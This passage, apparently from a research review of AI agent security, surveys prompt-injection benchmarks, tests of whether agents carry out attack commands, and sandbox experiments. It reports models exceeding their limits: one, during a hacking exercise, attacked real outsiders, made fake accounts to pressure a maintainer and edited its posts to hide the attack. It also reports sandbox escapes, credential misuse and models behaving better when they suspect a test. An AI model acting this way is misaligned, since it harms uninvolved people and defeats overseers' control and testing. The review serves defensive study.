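Liao and colleagues later tested newer models on 50 tasks chosen because earlier agents had failed them most often, and this time the agents had to find the planted text themselves. Attacks succeeded in 38 of 46 scored runs (83%) with Claude Opus 4.5 and in 25 of 50 with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the injection in the other 25. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026), published in August 2026, reports RedTeamCUA attack success rates of 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 15.6% for GPT-5.5, 16.4% for the teams' own Qwen-CUA model and 36.6% for the older Qwen3.7. It splits these rates by website and not by property, so it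 isn't clear whether disclosure is still the rarest outcome.

They also warn that an agent can look safe because it fails at its tasks. On the chat service, GPT-5.5 completed only 31.2% of the users' tasks, and attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time. Some attacks may have failed for the same reasons the users' tasks did.

### Scoring a single outcome

Some evaluators score a single event instead of these categories. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) places a protected item outside a container and tests whether the agent can reach it. This shows clearly whether the boundary held. But an agent that destroyed every file in a mounted folder and exhausted the host's memory would score zero if it never reached the item. Such damage could be the more likely loss for an operator who has given an agent a valuable project to work on.

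*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) instead uses 13 categories that mostly follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information to keeping access after a restart, so it also records preparation that hasn't yet damaged anything. However, its "Impact" category combines lost availability with altered data, which require different controls.

These three terms can refer to something other than the host. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an attack on integrity as one that alters the agent's behaviour, and an attack on availability as one that disrupts the agent's operation. By that definition, an agent that obeys a planted instruction has lost its integrity, even if the container stops every command it issues and scores 100% on the host's integrity.

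### What the categories hide

One act can damage several properties, but evaluators have to choose one to classify it under. *AgentHijack* and RedTeamCUA both include deleting a folder of course notes. *AgentHijack* classifies this as an attack on availability, while RedTeamCUA classifies it as an attack on integrity. RedTeamCUA classifies acts only by their immediate effect. Six of its 14 integrity goals are deletions, and three more lock the user's files behind a password. If those nine were counted as attacks on availability, the benchmark would have 5 integrity goals and 14 availability goals, without a change to any test. Another integrity goal adds a stranger's login key to the machine. The immediate effect is one extra line in a file, but the stranger may then be able to read everything in the account.

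The scores don't weigh severity either. Removing the last line of a text file counts as much as deleting a login key. An agent that fell for nine trivial attacks out of ten would score 90%, which is worse than the 10% for an agent that gave away a company's customer records in one test out of ten. Liao and colleagues compared targets by file name and found that attacks succeeded most often on ordinary files and least often on important system files. An overall success rate for these file attacks therefore overstates how often the agents damaged system files.

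The availability goals raise a similar problem, because an agent can achieve at least two of the five without anybody losing the use of the computer. One is to create 10,000 files of one megabyte each, about ten gigabytes in total, which could stop a small machine from working but would hardly matter on a large one. Another is to open ten terminal windows.

Harm to other people's systems may not appear in the scores. He and colleagues point out that an agent can flood a remote service with requests, search it for weaknesses or copy its data in bulk. The host's files and settings could be unchanged, so checking only the host would reveal no damage. However, they discuss these dangers separately and present the BashAgent experiment as a test of access to local resources. A container with an open network could protect its host completely and still let an agent attack other systems.

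It is therefore risky to compare percentages from different tests. The mix of tasks made little difference to BashAgent's overall rate, but GPT-4o's 66% on RedTeamCUA would fall to 51% if each property had equal weight. The rule for scoring repeated runs also matters. If each run has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 49% (1 − 0.8³).

The choice of tasks and starting point can change the result just as much. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43% on the main RedTeamCUA tests. On the 50 high-risk tasks, it scored 100% when it started at the planted text and 50% when it had to find the text itself. The drop from 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.7% for Opus 4.8 may therefore be partly due to the choice of tasks as well as to better resistance.

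Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found an even larger gap in attack success rates between two sets of tasks. On web tasks, hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed in all 140 attempts. On separate coding tasks, where the attacker put instructions in the add-on "skills" that agents load, attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time.

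## Tests of refusal: why trained models still produce attack commands

Saban found a gap between web tasks and coding tasks, which makes it hard to give a model's refusal rate as a single number. That hardly mattered in 2024, because gpt-3.5-turbo wrote attack commands for 90 of 95 malicious tasks. RedCode and AgentHarm, two other early tests of whether agents refuse harmful work, are also from 2024. Developers have improved their training a great deal since then, so the claim that training can't be enough now needs an argument that doesn't depend on old models, and some evidence about newer ones.

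People usually give several reasons why even a well-trained model will occasionally write an attack command, and argue that occasional attack commands are enough to be a problem.

### Permission that the model can't check

The same command can be routine work or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and whether they had the right to. An engineer might delete an old customer database on its owner's orders, or a thief might delete it using a stolen password. The model usually can't tell which is happening, because it has only the text of the request and whatever its tools can read, and an attacker can write a request that looks legitimate.

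A developer could train the model to refuse all deletions, but that would make it useless for administration. If the developer instead trains it to judge whether a deletion seems legitimate, it will sometimes judge wrongly. Better training improves these guesses, but the model still can't know whether the deletion is legitimate. People have the same problem, and companies still rely on their judgement. A model can also ask when in doubt, but the answer may come from the same person who lied in the request.

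CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a case from Australia in August 2026. A consumer's agent that was booking a gym class cancelled a stranger's reservation, though nobody had asked it to. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system, which didn't check whose reservation was being cancelled. CoSAI points out that a container would not have helped, because the agent needed its connection to the booking system to do its job. The fix is for the booking system to let customers cancel only their own reservations. This part of the argument therefore supports controls outside the model in general, but supports containers only where the harm requires access that the task doesn't.

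### Harm made of ordinary steps

Administrators routinely list accounts, read settings files and copy folders. Data theft can consist of the same steps, so a model that evaluates each step separately may not refuse any of them.

In *Your Harness is Not Secure*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how often agents comply with different kinds of harmful tasks. They first posted the work in October 2025 and have since revised it with newer models and renamed their benchmark from AdvCUA to AdvCLI. The study covers seven command-line agents and nine models in 14 combinations. The attacker is an employee or other insider who can only send requests to the agent. The agent works in a small simulated company made of three containers on a closed network: an employee's workstation, an administration server and a web server. All the data are invented, and the researchers reset everything after each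 task.

In 40 of the 140 tasks, the request states a harmful goal outright. Another 74 also name a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave, and 26 combine several stages into a complete attack. Luo and colleagues count a task as started if the agent uses a tool at least once, and as completed if a checking program finds the harmful effect on the system. With the three groups weighted equally, agents started 52.03% of the tasks and completed 29.76% on average. Weighting every task equally gives about 58% and 35%.

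The table shows some of the combinations. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks started, then the percentage completed.

| Agent and model | Outright requests | Requests naming a technique | Multi-stage attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 72.5 / 35.0 | 91.9 / 51.4 | 61.5 / 23.1 |
| ReAct, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.0 / 35.0 | 70.3 / 51.4 | 15.4 / 3.8 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.0 / 50.0 | 85.1 / 62.2 | 88.5 / 57.7 |
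| OpenAI Agent SDK, GPT-5.4 | 30.0 / 15.0 | 48.6 / 31.1 | 15.4 / 11.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.5 / 7.5 | 52.7 / 24.3 | 34.6 / 30.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.5 / 17.5 | 47.3 / 21.6 | 23.1 / 15.4 |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.1 | 27.5 / 15.0 | 86.5 / 62.2 | 53.8 / 23.1 |
| Average of all 14 | 44.5 / 24.5 | 71.5 / 46.1 | 40.1 / 18.7 |

Refusal can work well on outright requests. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on only 3 of the 40, but it started 39 of the 74 tasks that named a technique. Luo and colleagues suggest that the technical detail gives the agent steps to follow, many of which resemble ordinary administration, debugging or security testing.

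Agents completed 55% of the outright tasks they started and 65% of the technique tasks they started. Estimated from the averages, about 15 points of the 22-point rise in completed attacks come from agents starting more often, and 7 come from agents finishing more of what they started. Most of the rise therefore comes from agents refusing less often, and the rest comes from the added detail helping them finish.

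Tasks that involved obtaining passwords and other credentials had the highest average completion rate of any attack type, at 57%, compared with 30% for sending data out of the company. Luo and colleagues think this may be because looking for credentials resembles gathering information or checking security. Sending data out also has more ways to fail, which could explain some of the gap.

How often a model refuses also depends heavily on the program that runs it. DeepSeek V4 Pro started 4 of the 26 multi-stage attacks in ReAct, a simple loop from the AgentBench framework, and 23 of the 26 in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A model's developer therefore can't promise much about how often the model will refuse inside an agent someone else built.

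The start rates overstate how willing the agents were, because an agent that looks at one folder and then declines counts as having started the task. For the same reason, they aren't comparable with the 90 of 95 from 2024, which counted attack commands. The completion rates don't have this problem. The benchmark also gives the agent each multi-stage attack in a single request that contains the whole plan. It doesn't test sending the stages separately, when refusal would probably be weakest.

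A short addition to the prompt, which left the harmful instruction unchanged, raised Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate on technique tasks from 21.6% to 50.0%. Luo and colleagues also tested separate filters that screen requests for harmful content. Llama Guard 4 let through 28.75% of the technique requests, and OpenAI's moderation service let through 83.75%. These filters have the same difficulty as the model because they too can judge only the text.

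### Instructions from somebody else

To resist prompt injection, a model has to tell the user's input from text that an attacker has written in a file or web page. RedTeamCUA's attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.6, which suggests that developers have made progress, though the choice of tasks may explain part of the drop.

Such training depends on the model noticing that an instruction didn't come from the user, and sometimes nothing in the text shows this. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, got an agent to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The malicious instructions were part of a routine-looking task that reached the model as the user's own request, so even a model that completely distrusted files and web pages would have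 had no reason to treat them differently from any other user request.

### Harm without bad intent

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hard hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, the agent took action on the live internet against real people or organisations uninvolved in the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

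In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that others will install). It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

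Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it was trying to complete the exercise, so the model had no malicious request to refuse. The conditions were unusual, though. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the cyber safeguards, the filters that developers put around a model to block hacking. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the exercise look impossible by permitted means. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked outsiders even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

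AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machine kept the agents away from AISI's other systems as intended, but the network permission let them reach systems outside AISI. AISI could probably have blocked most or all of the 19 actions without changing the model, by closing the network or limiting it to the few sites from which the agents needed to download tools.

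One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for part of the exercise. It had called the people it attacked "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks an agent's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and neutralised wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.

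From that point, Mythos 5 continued the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real project. The cyber safeguards were off again.

Even with all 16 statements in the summary, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They also asked the model about the attack directly at the same point. About four added statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

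An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When a section saying not to attack was added to the summary, the number of runs in which Mythos 5 continued fell from 25 to 3. With so few runs, the true rate of continuing despite the prohibition could be between about 3% and 31%. The prohibition might also have worked better in the user's instructions, where an operator would normally put it. Still, the result suggests that an operator should tell an agent what it may not do, rather than expect it to infer this from the facts.

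Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The finding depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

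Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 reasoned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. In some answers, Mythos 5 took the computer's clock showing 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although the model was released that year. The researchers also consider that training might have taught the model to answer questions about harm correctly but not to apply the lesson in long, difficult tasks. They don't know enough about Anthropic's training to check this. If either explanation is right, a developer who asks a model whether an act is wrong may learn little about whether an agent will do it.

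Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In a September 2026 assessment of other incidents involving its models, Anthropic also found biased reasoning about whether the internet was real. It also found what it calls recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

### What newer models do

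Mythos 5 did worst of the models AISI compared, and most of the others did far better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises similar to the one in July, again with the safeguards off. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it stopped before doing so, what reasons it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
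|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

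Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, and they mostly stopped for the right reason. This improvement came within months and is the best evidence here that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. The attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that rise in September. GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 usually stopped when it hit practical difficulties, and a more capable model might have got past them.

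The models' suspicions about the test complicate both trends. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so it may behave differently on a real network. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that somebody might be testing its alignment, while Anthropic's later models raised that possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those later models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. A model that behaves well whenever it might be under observation will behave well quite often, but an operator who leaves an agent alone overnight wouldn't want to rely on that.

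Anthropic's own test is closer to everyday use. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but seldom did anything bad there. In *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Loupia (2026) reports that the latest models misused credentials or files within reach in 0.6% to 1.6% of tests, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

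Cross gives a misuse rate of 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's test. The same model tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of AISI's simulated exercises. The two tests measure different acts, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a reader who had seen only AISI's result would have expected a much lower misuse rate on Anthropic's.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried three ways to keep models inside the sandbox: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a tool for reporting holes, and separately checking its actions before they run. Such measures reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, and Cross gives the range as 68% to 96%. For a model that reaches outside in 32% of cases, that would leave between about 1% and 10%. This is a large reduction for very little work, and it agrees with AISI's finding that a plain prohibition stopped most of the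 attacks. However, these rates are for sandboxes with deliberate holes, and the models could not have reached outside without them.

### Low rates over many tasks

Suppose that training brings the chance of a harmful command down to *p* per task. If tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such command in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, the chance is about 63%, the same as for a user who sends a thousand malicious requests, but no one here needs to be attacking. Two hundred employees who each give an agent five tasks reach a thousand tasks in a day. The chance is about 10% for 100 tasks and over 99% for 5,000. To keep it at 5% for 1,000 tasks, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about one in 20,000.

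Tasks aren't really independent, and Luo and colleagues' data show how much this can matter. They gave eight of their combinations five attempts at each task and counted the task as completed if any attempt succeeded. The average completion rate rose from 27.7% to 42.2%. It would have risen to about 80% if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success. Some tasks evidently succeed nearly every time and others almost never, and retrying those that almost never succeed adds little. DeepSeek V4 Pro in ReAct gained nothing from four extra attempts at the multi-stage attacks. But Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 24.3% to 70.3% on technique tasks, close to the 75% that independence predicts.

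The 63% is therefore probably too high for a company whose tasks resemble each other. The expected number of harmful commands is still one per thousand tasks, but if failures cluster, the company will have long periods with no harmful commands and then several at once, for example when many agents read the same poisoned file.

Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Opus 5.5's clean record covers 300 runs of 100 scenarios. Those scenarios were unusually likely to provoke failures, so its failure rate in ordinary work may be far lower, but the test can't establish that.

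None of this rules out relying on training alone. If an agent works on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it, an operator might accept one harmful command in a thousand tasks without further isolation. Training might also be enough for more important systems if developers reached one failure in ten million, but the operator would have to trust a rate that no one has measured, for a model that the developer may replace next month. CoSAI calls protections inside the model "soft controls" because they differ between providers and versions, and because further training can remove them from a model whose weights anyone can download. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that evaluation environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as ...".

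The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could cause, and reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. Meanwhile, the company has given its agents more access. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. If a developer cuts the failure rate to a tenth while operators let agents reach a hundred times as much of value, the expected loss rises tenfold.

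## Later experiments that change the isolation and keep the model

Anthropic's division of risk into likelihood and damage suggests an experiment that holds the agent's commands constant, changes what they can reach, and measures the damage. In their work on BashAgent, He and colleagues did roughly this, but they didn't publish the container's settings or test ordinary work in it. Several studies from 2026 fill part of that gap, though none repeats the experiment exactly, and most of the researchers tested a system they had built themselves.

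### What a sandbox adds to other controls

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) placed a series of controls between an agent and a Windows 11 computer. A policy gate compares each proposed action with fixed rules and allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. A separate program runs only what the gate has approved. Finally, an operating-system sandbox lets the running command write to a working folder and little else. This sandbox does a similar job to a container, though it isn't one.

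Jing tested eight versions of this setup on the same 313 prepared cases, so no version could benefit from a model happening to write milder commands. In the terms used for BashAgent, acceptance is fixed at 100% and only execution varies. The main results come from 117 disguised harmful commands that a rule might not recognise.

| Controls in place | Attacks that got through, of 117 | Attack success rate |
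|---|---|---|
| None (direct execution) | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| All controls except the sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
| All controls and the sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The last two versions differ only in the sandbox. The version with it blocked 27 more attacks and let through none that the other had stopped, which is why Jing credits the sandbox with the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. The earlier steps each changed several things at once, so they don't show the effect of any single control. Because Jing added the sandbox last, an attack that both the gate and the sandbox would have stopped is credited to the gate. The sandbox might have accounted for a larger share if Jing had added it first.

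The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing used a program to estimate what the sandbox would block across the full set of cases. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 had an effect, or 7.6%. The two rates match largely by luck. The program had predicted a rate of 3.0% for the same 66 commands. It had also predicted that five of the 94 would have an effect, but none of those was among the five that did.

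Jing made a simpler comparison that gives better evidence, running the same commands with the sandbox on and off. In 45 of the 88 valid pairs, the command ran only with the sandbox off, and in none did it run only with the sandbox on. If the sandbox made no difference, that result would be as unlikely as 45 coin tosses all landing on the same side. Switching the sandbox on or off also changed how the system handled approval requests, but this probably explains few of the 45 failures, since only four of the 94 commands failed at the approval stage with the sandbox on.

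Three of the five real successes deleted files inside the working folder, where the agent is allowed to make changes. Stray files made the fourth hard to interpret. The fifth deleted a file outside the folder because the sandbox restricted deletions less widely than writes, which Jing's prediction program had missed. The sandbox didn't block reading either, so these figures are evidence about integrity and availability much more than about confidentiality. They also come from one computer with one operating system. Jing also saw the effects of full access by accident when, in the first attempt to run the commands without the sandbox, two of them reached the live copy of the control system and deleted a protected file.

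Jing also tested whether an instruction to the model could replace these controls. Three models judged 150 of the cases under an instruction to require explicit approval before anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Jing counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. The models would have done better if an attentive person had answered these requests. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of all its answers.

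### The same attacks with different models

Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on four personal agents, all using the same real model, Qwen3.5-122B. They ran each agent in a virtual machine that they reset before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, so the score didn't depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

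OpenClaw has no sandbox by default. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite that runs many of its tools in a sandbox. Nanobot is a small agent with an optional sandbox, which the researchers switched on. NemoClaw puts OpenClaw itself inside a container and filters its network traffic. The table groups the attacks by the protection that should stop them and leaves out attacks that didn't apply to an agent.

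| Protection that should stop the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what tools may run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and of add-on skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
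| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw and NemoClaw come closest to the two variants of BashAgent, since they are the same agent without and with a container, apart from a different chat service and possibly a different version. The container stopped five of the 16 attacks: four of the five in the sandboxing group, and one that made the agent fetch an arbitrary web page. Most of the other 11 attacks misused things inside the container. For example, one user could get any of the four agents to reveal another user's secret. A container around the whole agent doesn't prevent this, because both users' data are inside it.

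The sandboxes also had gaps. According to Pirch and colleagues, minor mistakes let an attacker change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions.

In a side experiment, they repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. They describe these models as cooperative and report that most attacks on IronClaw met no objection. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

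| Model | OpenClaw, all 16 attacks | OpenClaw, 5 sandboxing attacks | IronClaw, 12 applicable attacks | IronClaw, 5 sandboxing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

This is nearly the experiment that the 2024 study lacked, with cooperative and less cooperative models each run with and without isolation. On OpenClaw, between none and all five of the sandboxing attacks succeeded, depending on the model. On IronClaw, the attack on the agent's settings succeeded with every model and the other four always failed. The sandbox therefore made the outcome independent of the model. It stopped attacks that had succeeded with some models on OpenClaw, but GPT-5.5, which was safe from the settings attack on OpenClaw, was not safe from it on IronClaw.

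Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. This fits their IronClaw results much better than their OpenClaw results, where using GPT-5.5 cut the number of successful attacks by more than two thirds. But to save money, they made little effort to adapt their prompts to the new models. When they did adapt one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a simple prompt injection overcame the model's refusal. An attacker who kept trying would probably get more than five attacks past GPT-5.5.

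### Isolating the shell or all the tools

BashAgent had only a shell, so isolating the shell isolated the whole agent. OpenClaw can also change files through a separate tool. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) show how much that tool matters by comparing two of OpenClaw's optional settings. One restricts the shell to a few read-only commands or turns it off, and the other runs all tools in a Docker container. They tested both settings with four models against an attack that, to succeed, must make a lasting change to the agent's configuration, get a harmful command to run later, and reach another agent.

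| Part of the attack | Neither setting | Shell restricted | All tools in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to the agent's settings | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful command runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack reaches another agent | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

The restricted shell and the container did equally well in the last row, but they differed in how they handled changes to the agent's settings. With the shell restricted, the attacker still changed those settings about as often as before, because the agent made the changes with its file tool. Zhang and colleagues warn that the full attack would work again as soon as somebody relaxed the restriction. In the container, the changes went to temporary files that disappeared at the end of the session and never reached the host, "regardless of model behaviour".

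The zeros in the container column therefore follow from the container's design, and the trials mainly confirmed that it worked as intended. An operator could undo the protection by mounting the real settings folder with write access.

Zhang and colleagues also added security rules to the agent's instructions. The strictest rules they found in public templates reduced the success rate of the full attack from 65% to 37%. A written prohibition worked far better in the replay of the Mythos 5 incident, but no attacker was telling the model to do otherwise in that test.

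### Misuse of permitted actions

Isolation restricts which files, programs and addresses an agent can reach, but it can't determine whether the agent is using them for the right purpose. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit with a system they first described in 2025. The system covers Model Context Protocol servers, which are programs that supply agents with tools through a common standard. These servers often run with all the permissions of the person who started the agent. AgentBound puts each one in a container with a list of what it may use.

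They first tested a server they had built to steal a login key. With full access, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key. This is only one server, but the test separates the effect of blocking the network from the effect of blocking access to the key, which He and colleagues' result combines. If the operator later opened the network, the second setup would leak the key, but the full sandbox still wouldn't.

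The researchers next tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight outright and one in part. Of the five that got past it, one tricked the agent into sending cryptocurrency to the wrong recipient, and another let an attacker tamper with a database that the server needed for its normal work. In both cases, the server used only what its list allowed. A rule can permit or forbid contact with a payment service, but the connection alone doesn't show whom the user meant to pay. The researchers wrote the lists for ten of the servers by hand during the tests, when they could already study the attacks, so an ordinary operator might stop fewer attacks.

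The results in *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) give a sense of how much damage an agent can do within its permissions. Zhao ran 80 scripted attacks, and all of them succeeded with full access. In an ordinary sandbox that let the agent edit the original project files, 85% still succeeded with the network on and 60% with it off. None succeeded in Zhao's own system, where the agent works on a copy of the project and the real passwords and keys stay outside the sandbox. A person must approve changes before they reach the original, either one set at a time or in advance for a limited period. Changes to files that could run automatically later always need separate approval.

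The approval step restores the judgement that a sandbox lacks, but it depends on the approver paying attention. The choice of attacks also favours the system. Zhao reports that switching off any one component lets exactly one category of attack succeed again, which suggests that the attacks were chosen to match the components. With different attacks, the success rate could easily have been well below 85% against the ordinary sandbox and above zero against Zhao's system.

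Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, argue for dividing the task instead. The danger is greatest when one process has private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside, a combination that Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An ordinary step may need all three, so a single sandbox around the whole task can't remove the combination. Their tool, Sandlock, runs a task as a chain of stages, each with its own restrictions, and data pass between stages only through a pipe, a one-way kernel channel.

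Suppose an agent summarises customers' emails and posts the summary on a company's website. The stage that reads the emails can run without a network connection, and the stage that posts the summary can run without access to the mailbox. A malicious email might take control of the first stage, but that stage cannot contact the attacker directly.

It could still put a customer's address in the summary, and the second stage would publish it. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the kernel limits what each stage can do, not what the data in the pipe contain. The kernel also doesn't check whether the author has divided the task sensibly. The restrictions worked in all ten short tests, one of which confirmed that a stage couldn't read a folder open only to its neighbour. The tests didn't involve a model or prompt injection, so the case for splitting tasks rests mainly on the design.

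### Speed and useful work

In Jing's test of 54 ordinary tasks, the sandbox wrongly blocked 6 (11.1%), while the policy gate blocked none. With so few tasks, the sandbox's true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. Jing attributes the blocked tasks to the sandbox allowing changes only in the working folder, while the gate also allowed them in a temporary area. An operator could prevent much of this wrongful blocking by giving the sandbox and the gate the same boundary.

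The 11.1% is a rate per action, and real jobs take many actions. If each step had an independent 11.1% chance of being blocked, a ten-step job would run without interruption only about 31% of the time. The other 69% would not necessarily fail, because an agent can often find another permitted way to do a step, though it can waste a good deal of time looking.

Closing the network disrupts an agent's work more. Zhao notes that it stops the agent from installing software its project depends on and from using online services. Many programming jobs therefore can't use a fully closed network, the simplest strong setting, and the operator has to maintain a list of permitted addresses instead.

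Someone also has to write the permissions. Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them from each server's code and compared the drafts for 48 servers with lists written by people. The drafts matched the human lists on 96.5% of individual permissions, but only 28 of the 48 complete lists were identical. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions missing from the draft. A missing permission is safer than an unnecessary one, but the tool may fail until someone adds it.

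The slowdown is small by comparison. AgentBound's containers added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started, and on average less than a millisecond to each later operation. Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds of starting time. A short command took around a quarter of a second in Docker, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. Redis, a database program, handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did with no isolation, and showed no measurable loss in Sandlock. Docker did better when Sandlock had to check each network message, which raised the time for a round trip from 20 to 55 millionths of a second.

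Wang and Zheng compared their own tool with a competitor on one workstation, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other machines. A quarter-second delay hardly matters for a container that stays open through a long session, since a single model reply can take several seconds. It becomes noticeable if the agent starts a new container for every command and runs dozens of commands a minute.

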